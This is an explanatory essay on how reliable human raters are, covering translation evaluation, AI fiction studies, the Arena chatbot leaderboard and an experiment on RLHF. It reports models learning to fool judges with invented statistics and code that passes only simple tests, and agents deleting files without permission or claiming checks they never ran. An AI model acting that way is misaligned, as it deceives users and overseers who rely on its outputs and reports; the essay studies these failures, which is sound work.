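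The professionals ranked the systems almost identically whether they marked errors or gave a single score, so the choice of rater mattered more than the scoring method. For individual passages, however, the two methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Professional ratings are therefore much safer as ground truth for comparing systems than for judging individual passages. Even to rank systems dependably, Freitag and colleagues estimated that about 950 ratings per system are needed for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

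Other people can check a professional's error mark by comparing the highlighted words with the source and judging whether the translator got them wrong. They can't do this with a score of 5 out of 6, which doesn't identify any particular error. This answers the possible objection that Freitag and colleagues argue in a circle by treating the professionals' error marks as the standard and then faulting the crowd for departing from it.

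### Why crowds missed the errors

In both language pairs, most major errors were mistranslations. A mistranslated sentence can read well, so a rater has to compare it closely with the source to find the error. Raters who judge mainly by how the English or German reads will miss it.

Some lay raters seem to compare a translation with its source word by word, which puts free translations at a disadvantage. For one English-to-German entry, researchers had linguists rephrase existing translations as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, and the original WMT raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked it at or near the bottom. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. A free translation is harder to rate because the rater has to judge whether a different expression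 means the same thing, rather than check each word.

Crowdworkers also tend to be lenient. Toral and colleagues describe an earlier project covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

Many raters work too fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) collected new ratings of English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition. One group of raters was 13 professional translators selected through tests and interviews. Another was in-house raters who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need a degree or experience in translation. The in-house group used a form nearly identical to that of the original WMT raters, while the professionals used a more detailed one.

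| | Original WMT raters | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked per passage | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The in-house raters marked about five times as many errors as the original raters on the same form, so Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of raters may matter more than the design of the form. The in-house raters did not need translation credentials, yet they marked almost as many major errors as the professionals. The additional errors that the professionals marked were mostly minor. Much of the apparent lack of expertise in crowd ratings may therefore be a lack of time, training or motivation. However, the in-house raters caught only about half of the errors that the professionals marked.

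The study doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because expertise, time, pay and the form all varied together, and Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people try every form. But the extra care changed the results. On the same sample, the original overall scores showed no statistically significant difference among seven of the eight translations, while the professionals' scores separated the eight into seven distinct groups. The professionals also rated the best machine above the human translator for accuracy (83.7 against 80.8 out of 100) and below for fluency (84.1 against 87.1). Whether machines have overtaken people at this task therefore depends on how much weight one gives each quality, which a single score does not show.

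### Professionals miss errors too

Marking more errors is an improvement only if the errors are real. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this with professional translators who mark errors regularly. When the translators reviewed their own work, they kept more than 80% of their marks and added 30% more for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. An expert evidently misses many errors in a single pass.

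The researchers also mixed false error marks with the real ones, placing them on words that no earlier rater had faulted. On average, the translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. Most raters did better than these averages suggest, but one accepted 79%. Showing experts earlier ratings therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, because they can defer to a mark that they believe a colleague made.

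Reviewing raised agreement between independent raters from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 when both sides worked from reviewed ratings. A score of 1 means that two raters marked exactly the same characters with the same severity. Riley and colleagues interpret the increase as a gain in quality, which is reasonable, although agreement alone does not prove it.

Raters still disagree more about minor errors than major ones, and they disagree most about whether a passage has any errors at all. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared several rounds of human error marking on data from WMT's 2023 competition. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between raters was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and only 0.10 for identifying passages with no errors. These passages were long, and someone will nearly always object to a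 phrase in several paragraphs of even a good translation. As machines make fewer major errors, rankings depend more on minor ones, so expert ground truth becomes less reliable as developers need it to make finer distinctions.

### How WMT recruits and instructs its raters

WMT's raters remain a mixed group, although it no longer relies on anonymous crowds comparing one English text with another. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) calls them professional annotators, but the details varied by language, as these examples from 2025 show. Agreement is the correlation between raters' scores on a set of passages that everyone rated.

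| From English to | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | Professional translators or linguists working for Microsoft | 0.23, 0.28 |
| Icelandic | Paid translators with 3 to 25 years' experience | 0.69 |
| Estonian | Professional translators from a language company | 0.53 |
| Italian | Staff of the AI company Cohere who regularly rate chatbot output | 0.51 |
| Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Ukrainian | Bilingual workers with good records on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka | 0.96, 0.85, 0.64 |
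| Serbian, Russian, Maasai | Bilingual workers with good records on Toloka | 0.57, 0.36, 0.17 |

A wide spread of quality among translations raises the correlation between ratings, so Toloka's workers did not necessarily rate Arabic better than Microsoft's linguists rated Chinese. The average scores of the Arabic systems ran from 1 to 77 out of 100, partly because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and raters can easily agree that a translation in the wrong variety is bad. The Chinese systems all scored between 70 and 89. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

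For most languages, raters began with an interactive tutorial. They then did tasks of about an hour, in which they saw several passages of a document together, marked each error as major or minor, and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first was meant to make the scores more considered. For speech, raters could play the original video. Two raters scored each passage. The organisers dropped their usual checks for careless work, which they considered costly and unreliable. They had every rater complete the same control task to estimate who was harsh and who was lenient.

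A follow-up on Serbian suggests that this did not catch all the rating errors. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation reviewed the marks and found that raters had missed non-existent words and marked correct passages as wrong. Some raters had marked every word of a translation as an error because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then given such translations scores from 10 to 90. This was one person's review, but leaving a non-existent word unmarked is hard to defend as a difference of opinion.

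In the 2025 results, human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations had not been edited as a published book would be, and that raters' style preferences may have played a part. They also noted that literary texts received the highest scores of any type. That may be because raters who look for errors give full marks to a translation without any, even if it has lost the author's voice.

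The organisers changed the procedure again for 2026, planning to have people rate nearly every system instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones they saw (WMT, 2026). The 2025 competition had shown the danger of relying on those scores, when one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar scores. The new instructions also counted ignoring a request, such as one for a formal tone, as an error.

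Raters now compare translations directly. They see three systems' outputs at once, with the surrounding document, according to WMT's (2026) instructions for a related task. Their tool, which Zouhar and Kocmi designed for this purpose (*Pearmut*, 2026), includes tutorials and attention checks. The organisers' partners for translation and rating still include universities, language institutes and Toloka. *In the Blind* (2026), an analysis of the released data, counts 383 raters, who marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. WMT uses these marks as ground truth for testing automatic error detection, so software is penalised for finding errors that the raters missed.

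### Fifteen novels and fifteen avid readers

People who read a novel in translation rarely look at the original, and a list of errors may not capture what they enjoy. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the intended audience, recruiting 15 people who read 12 to 120 books a year. They chose 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels that had just come out in English translation. To produce competing translations, they used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which translated, reviewed and revised the text in several rounds.

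Two readers assessed each book. They read an excerpt of about 8,000 words in one version and then in the other, without knowing which was which, and said which they would rather continue reading. At least a day later, they went through the same excerpt in pairs of passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and poor wording, and picked the better passage in each pair.

In the close comparisons of short passages, readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 cases, or 68%. For whole excerpts they preferred it in 19 of 30, or 63%. Thirty judgments are too few to rule out chance, but the result for short passages remained significant after the researchers allowed for repeated judgments by the same readers on the same books. Readers often described the AI version as perfectly readable, but its quality was less even. They highlighted at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the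 AI passages, compared with 12% of the human passages.

The preference also depended heavily on the book. Readers chose the AI version in 4% of the passages from one novel and 88% of those from another, where both readers favoured it. A test of two or three novels could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

After reading both versions, readers correctly identified the AI one in 17 of 30 cases, close to chance. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI writing, such as that it uses many dashes or avoids swearing. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. This belief may have influenced their preference, or they may have assumed that the better text must be human. Either way, prejudice against AI can explain little of the human translators' overall lead, because readers so often mistook one version for the other.

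Readers agreed more often on short passages than on whole excerpts. The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the excerpt in only six of 15 cases, which is no better than chance. They chose the same version of a short passage 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both thought one version was much better. Comparing short passages is more reliable, but it is less like reading a novel, and a reader who repeatedly chooses the smoother passage may still find the other version more absorbing as a book.

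These readers were lay raters who did not have to be translators, and they judged only the English. Their approval is good evidence about whether people who buy translated novels will enjoy one, but no evidence that the translation is faithful to the Polish or Japanese. All the automatic measures the researchers tried, including one that uses a language model as the judge, favoured the AI versions and failed to predict what readers liked.

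### How writers and general readers rated AI fiction

Original fiction, unlike a translation, has no source text against which to check a rater's judgment. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and lay judgments of such fiction. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The lay raters were 516 college-educated people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific.

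The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The MFA writers, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. Readers then saw an unlabeled pair of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair and had to explain their choices in two or three sentences.

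The results take the form of odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives

OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, a higher value favours AI, and a lower value favours the human writer. Because the ratio is the square of the odds that readers chose AI, it looks more extreme than their actual choices. An odds ratio of 4 means readers chose AI twice as often as the human, or 67% of the time.

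In the table, "prompted" means AI systems that received only the instructions, and "fine-tuned" means versions of ChatGPT that the researchers trained further on one author's complete works. The shares for prompted AI are approximate values calculated from the formula.

| | MFA writers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
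| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, match with author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, match with author's style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

When comparing the quality of human and prompted AI text, the MFA writers preferred the human excerpt nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI. A developer's conclusion about the same system would therefore depend on which group they asked.

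After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. The MFA writers now favored them narrowly for quality and strongly for style, and general readers favored them by a wider margin. The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers fine-tuned models for only 30 of the 50 authors and used one AI excerpt for each. The MFA writers' narrow preference for quality is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to choosing AI between about 52% and 63% of the time.

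The MFA writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. After the models were fine-tuned, the writers' kappa for quality reached 0.67, even though they chose human and AI writing almost equally often overall. They were therefore agreeing on which individual excerpts were good, regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote them.

General readers' low kappa does not mean that they chose at random. A large lay panel can be nearly as reliable as a small expert one and still give the opposite answer. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average rating as k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of raters and r is the agreement between individuals. Using kappa as a rough stand-in for r gives a combined reliability of about 0.68 for three MFA writers judging the quality of prompted text, and about 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each of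 those pairs. A second panel of 19 general readers would therefore choose much the same excerpts as the first.

### Do experts perceive more, or like different things?

One explanation is that the MFA writers noticed flaws that general readers overlooked, as professional translators notice mistranslations. The change after fine-tuning supports this, because the MFA writers' objection went away along with the features they were responding to. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, the MFA writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, while general readers did not mark such excerpts down. Clichés were part of what the MFA writers disliked, and accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and their choices before fine-tuning and practically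 none afterwards.

The question about style is closer to a question of fact than "which is better written?", because readers had the author's own passage in front of them. General readers were split evenly between prompted AI and the human writers, while MFA writers clearly favoured the humans. This looks more like general readers failing to perceive a difference than having different tastes, though an even split can also arise when people notice different aspects of an author's style.

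The other explanation is that the two groups want different things from fiction. General readers leaned towards the AI text on quality. If they had only missed the flaws, they would probably have chosen at random there too, so something about the text appealed to them. A reader may notice a familiar phrase and like it because it is easy to follow. Creative writing programmes teach students to avoid clichés, which could make them better judges of prose or only give them a shared set of dislikes. The MFA writers' high agreement is consistent with either.

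These experts' judgments also call for caution because the 28 writers who judged the excerpts had written the human ones. They never judged their own work, but they may have favoured the kind of prose that their programmes encourage. That cannot fully explain their judgments, since they preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to their colleagues'.

Both explanations are probably partly right, with perception mattering more in judgments of style and taste mattering more in judgments of quality. One could test this directly by pointing out the clichés to general readers and asking them to choose again. Readers who changed their minds would have missed the clichés the first time, while the rest would simply have different taste. A rater who learns that a translated sentence reverses the meaning of the original has a reason to withdraw their approval whatever their taste, but a reader who learns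 that a metaphor is common can reasonably still like it.

General readers' preferences also differ between studies. The avid readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study mostly preferred human prose, while Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers did not. The tasks differed in many ways, including length, and 450 words may be too short for repetitive or uneven writing to become tiresome. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite an online *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. The large sample makes the figure precise, but the readers chose to take part, and such a small majority is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

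For some purposes, general readers' preferences are the right standard, even if experts think they are mistaken. Chakrabarty and colleagues designed their study with American copyright law in mind. When a court decides whether an AI company may use books without permission, it considers whether the results could harm the market for the originals. That depends on what people would buy, so an MFA writer's low opinion of a text is weak evidence that it will not sell. The study's general readers are closer to the book-buying public, although they judged short excerpts without knowing the price or that a machine had written half of them.

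## Chatbot answers: public votes and convincing errors

The best-known ranking of chatbots, Arena, relies on people's preferences, even though people also ask chatbots questions with right and wrong answers. The website, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It lets anyone compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When it took its present name in early 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. AI companies use the votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, so voters' tastes and oversights can affect people who have never visited the site.

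### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types any question and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count, which prevents a famous model from winning on its reputation. Anyone can volunteer to vote, whether or not they know the subject.

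Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that links scores to choices in RLHF, but on a scale like that of chess ratings. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about 10 to 1. For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger model should win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of votes. The software calculates the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Unlike a simple count of wins, this method accounts for each opponent's strength, and it puts models that were never compared directly on the same scale.

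Many leads are much smaller than 100 points. In the week to 6 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points and all of the top ten had more than 1492, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The formula predicts that the leader would win only about 52% of votes against the model in tenth place. Claude Fable 5 led the runner-up by two points, but its score had a margin of error of five points even after 27,189 votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a finding that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

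A single score also averages over people who want different things. If half of voters always prefer a brief answer and the other half always prefer a detailed one, a terse model and a wordy model will tie, even though every voter prefers one to the other. And the score only compares models with each other. If two chatbots both recommend a low-fat diet to a patient with pancreatic cancer, one will win the vote unless the voter knows enough to reject both.

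Arena tries to remove careless and manipulative votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one filter that limits how often the same question counts, which discards about 10% of votes, and another that removes conversations in which people try to make the models reveal their names. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison partway through. It found that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. None of these measures would remove an error that most voters share.

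### What voters reward besides correctness

Voters like long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of each model's score came from the length and formatting of its answers. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model as if it were another competitor. For length alone, the probability that A wins becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)), where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B).

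Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and γ measures how strongly voters favour the longer answer. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference in length proportional. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) gives a z of only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. If long answers win more often than the strengths of their models predict, γ is positive, and models that write long answers no longer get credit for their length.

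The researchers corrected for length, headings, bold text and lists in the same way, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Voters may still have been right to prefer the longer answers. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, some things that make an answer longer also make it better, such as showing the steps of a calculation. The correction may penalise thorough answers as well as padded ones. It also does not account for errors, because a false statement gets the same adjustment as a true one of the same length and format. In August 2025, Arena left the correction off by default for its ranking of models that search the web, because style affected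 those votes differently. The AI company Scale AI runs a rival ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. One of them, Maverick, had done well on the site, but voters had seen a different version from the one the public could download. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the version voters saw was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

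Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not dispute the explanation. In a podcast interview that Willison quotes, he said the released model ranked lower because it wasn't tuned for the site. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

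The incident shows that a company can raise its rank by adapting a model to voters' tastes, without giving customers that model. The votes do not measure accuracy, so the incident does not show that the customised version was less accurate. It may well have been more pleasant to talk to, in which case the voters were not mistaken. Using their votes to promote a different model was misleading.

### Choosing the best of many scores

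A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules gave large companies an unfair advantage. The paper examined about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. Companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish the result only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4.

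Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, because the top score is probably partly due to luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average. That is most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider. It estimated that private testing gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to nothing as new votes arrived. It argued that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model.

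The operator is right that new votes will correct a score that was too high by chance. But private testing also lets a company find the version that voters like best, and new votes from the same public will not remove that advantage, because the voters really do prefer it. Whether that version is an improvement depends on whether the voters' preferences match what the company's customers need.

The other main complaint was that the site's data was shared unequally. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. Such data can help a company train models to suit the site's voters. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that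 ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment could not show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the figure, but the result still suggests that training on the site's questions helps a model with similar ones.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from the comparisons, although the site listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of questions changes after a model leaves, its old votes are no longer a fair basis for comparing it with newer models. LMArena promised to label retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

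Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its models in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and by June 2026 this business had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### Expert questions from anonymous voters

Arena introduced an "Expert" ranking in November 2025, based on the 5.5% of questions that are the most specific and need the deepest reasoning. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* describes these as questions from expert users, and the site's help page attributes them to "expert contributors". But the changelog describes selecting them by the question itself and doesn't mention anyone's qualifications. Arena also publishes rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, but these sort questions by subject, so a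 medical question may come from a patient or a doctor.

The expert ranking separates some models that score about the same in the general one. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points on general questions and Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert questions they had 1545 and 1440, a gap at which Claude should win about 65% of votes between the two. Among 139 models, those that reason at length before answering typically scored 15 points higher on expert questions than on general ones, while the others scored nine points lower.

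Arena attributes the sharper separation to experts' higher standards. But the expert questions are also harder, which could separate the models more sharply even if the same people voted on both sets. The study of AI fiction avoided this problem by showing writers and general readers the same excerpts. Arena could similarly ask general users to vote on the answers to expert questions. Until then, its expert ranking is better evidence about which models handle difficult questions than about how expert raters differ from lay ones.

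### Voters became stricter

On Arena, voting "both are bad" is the closest voters can come to calling an answer unacceptable. Chen and colleagues tested whether voters kept applying the same standard over time. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

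New users cannot fully explain this trend, because the same voters also became stricter, although the researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The trend also remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. Voters may have come to expect more as newer models improved, or they may have learned to notice more flaws. The data cannot separate these explanations. The later votes are more valid than the earlier ones if voters were noticing more real flaws, but they reflect only a different standard if voters had just come to expect more.

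Pairwise comparisons were more stable. In 2024, voters rejected more pairs outright over time, but the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. Developers can therefore compare preferences from different months more safely than verdicts on whether an answer is acceptable. For such verdicts, Chen and colleagues recommend having people judge some unchanged models alongside the new ones. Estimating each month's drift from the other models cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

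### Votes and factual accuracy

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Its software extracts the checkable claims from both answers, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on accuracy. Answers with no checkable claims receive no penalty, so a chatbot that refuses to answer cannot lose on accuracy, although it will probably lose the vote. By default, accuracy counts for 25% of the combined score.

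Arena checked more than 2 million claims this way. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If false claims were scattered at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one (1 − 0.87^5 is about 0.50). The share is likely to be lower because false claims probably cluster in answers to difficult questions. Even so, voters must often be choosing between answers that contain errors.

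Models' vote scores and accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models held steady or gained, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Arena suggests this is partly because a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote while including more mistakes.

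The weak correlation means that a high rank is poor evidence of accuracy. Voters may still consider accuracy, but they also judge whether an answer is relevant, clear and useful, and an accurate answer can fail to address the question. The accuracy scores are also imperfect because they depend on AI agents. Arena calibrated the agents against a set of verified claims, which should correct estimates that are generally too high or too low, but the agents can still misjudge individual claims.

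By late 2026, Arena was also supplementing votes in other ways. Since July it has used automatic scores to rate new models while it waits for votes, although its own research from September found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. In October it published an "Alignment Index" based on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models carried out tasks for users. According to Arena, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never run. A person who sees only the final message cannot easily tell that a check was never run, and may well prefer an answer that mentions one.

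### An experiment with known answers

Arena's voters usually have no answer key, so their votes alone cannot show how often wrong answers fool them. The most direct evidence comes from an older experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors more convincing. The researchers had people judge the model's answers from before and after this training, then compared the verdicts with gold labels.

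In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two answers, one of them wrong but tempting. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The questions came from a collection called QuALITY. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each one. The judges were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 if they were correct and $1.50 if they were wrong.

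In the programming task, a model wrote a short Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The judges were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers used small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. They first trained the models to imitate human answers, then used RLHF to optimize them for approval. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with rewards based on people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other with rewards from a reward model trained on Arena votes.

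Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how students tested programs. In a pilot study, students typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the collection. This proxy's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between students.

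For each task, the judges assessed the models' answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. No judge saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
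| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. When the reward came from ratings of arguments, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. These questions were probably harder than average, so the rates may be higher than they would be for a typical set of errors, and the increase after training is more informative than the rates themselves.

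The judges put at least as much effort into evaluating outputs written after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests. The rise in errors was also widespread, since between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the outputs written after RLHF.

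### How the errors became convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. Its argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or quote something irrelevant. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and used better evidence, whether selected or invented. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with quotations full of economic statistics that it had made up. A judge accepted the answer, citing the statistics.

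The programs changed in a similar way. They became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate parts, so the students relied more on running tests. The students usually wrote three to five tests, after the training had ended, yet the wrong programs passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but it usually failed a student's first test.

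Models can mislead people in this way without intending to deceive. The training rewarded whatever earned approval, and on a hard question, a small model may learn to argue better for the wrong answer more easily than it learns the right one. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

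### Would a larger group have caught them?

After the model was trained on Arena votes, judges were more likely to accept its wrong answers than to reject them, so they no longer met the condition of Condorcet's theorem on those answers. Suppose 11 judges vote independently on a wrong answer, without deliberating, and each accepts it with the probability that Wen and colleagues measured. That probability rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% after it, which raises the chance that a majority accepts the answer from about 41% to about 92%. Using 11 judges instead of one would therefore have made a wrong verdict slightly less likely before RLHF, but much more likely afterwards.

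For the programming task, the same calculation gives 7% before RLHF and 44% after. A majority of students would still do slightly better than a single student after RLHF, but most of the advantage of using a majority is gone.

These figures rest on the unrealistic assumption that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Suppose 60% of the wrong answers each fool 95% of judges, while the other 40% each fool a third of them. The average false positive rate is still about 70%, but a majority of 11 now accepts only about 65% of the wrong answers, because it rejects most of the less convincing ones. A very large crowd would accept 60%. The true figure depends on how judges' mistakes were distributed across the questions, which can't be determined from the average rates. The judges' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since all 11 would read the same invented statistics.

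### Skill, time and sources

Wen and colleagues found that the programmers' false positive rate rose by 18 points even though they were judging work in their own field, so some skill is not enough to prevent the increase. The experiment did not compare judges of different ability or give some of them more time, so it cannot show how much greater ability or more time would help.

More time would probably help with the reading task, because few people could read the whole passage in three minutes. The people who set the gold labels had no time limit, but they also had no AI arguing for the wrong answer while they answered the questions. In translation, too, raters who took longer marked more errors. But one of the rewards came from people who rated arguments without a time limit, and the model trained on it still learned to mislead, so more careful ratings during training don't guarantee that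 a model will avoid convincing errors later.

Access to sources helps only if people can use them. The readers could have searched the passage for the invented quotations. A genuine quotation taken out of context is harder to catch, because a reader who looks it up will find it and may conclude that the argument is sound. The programmers had a stronger check because they could run the program, and the result does not depend on how persuasive its author is. They were fooled less often than the readers, but they could catch only the failures they thought to test for.

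Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

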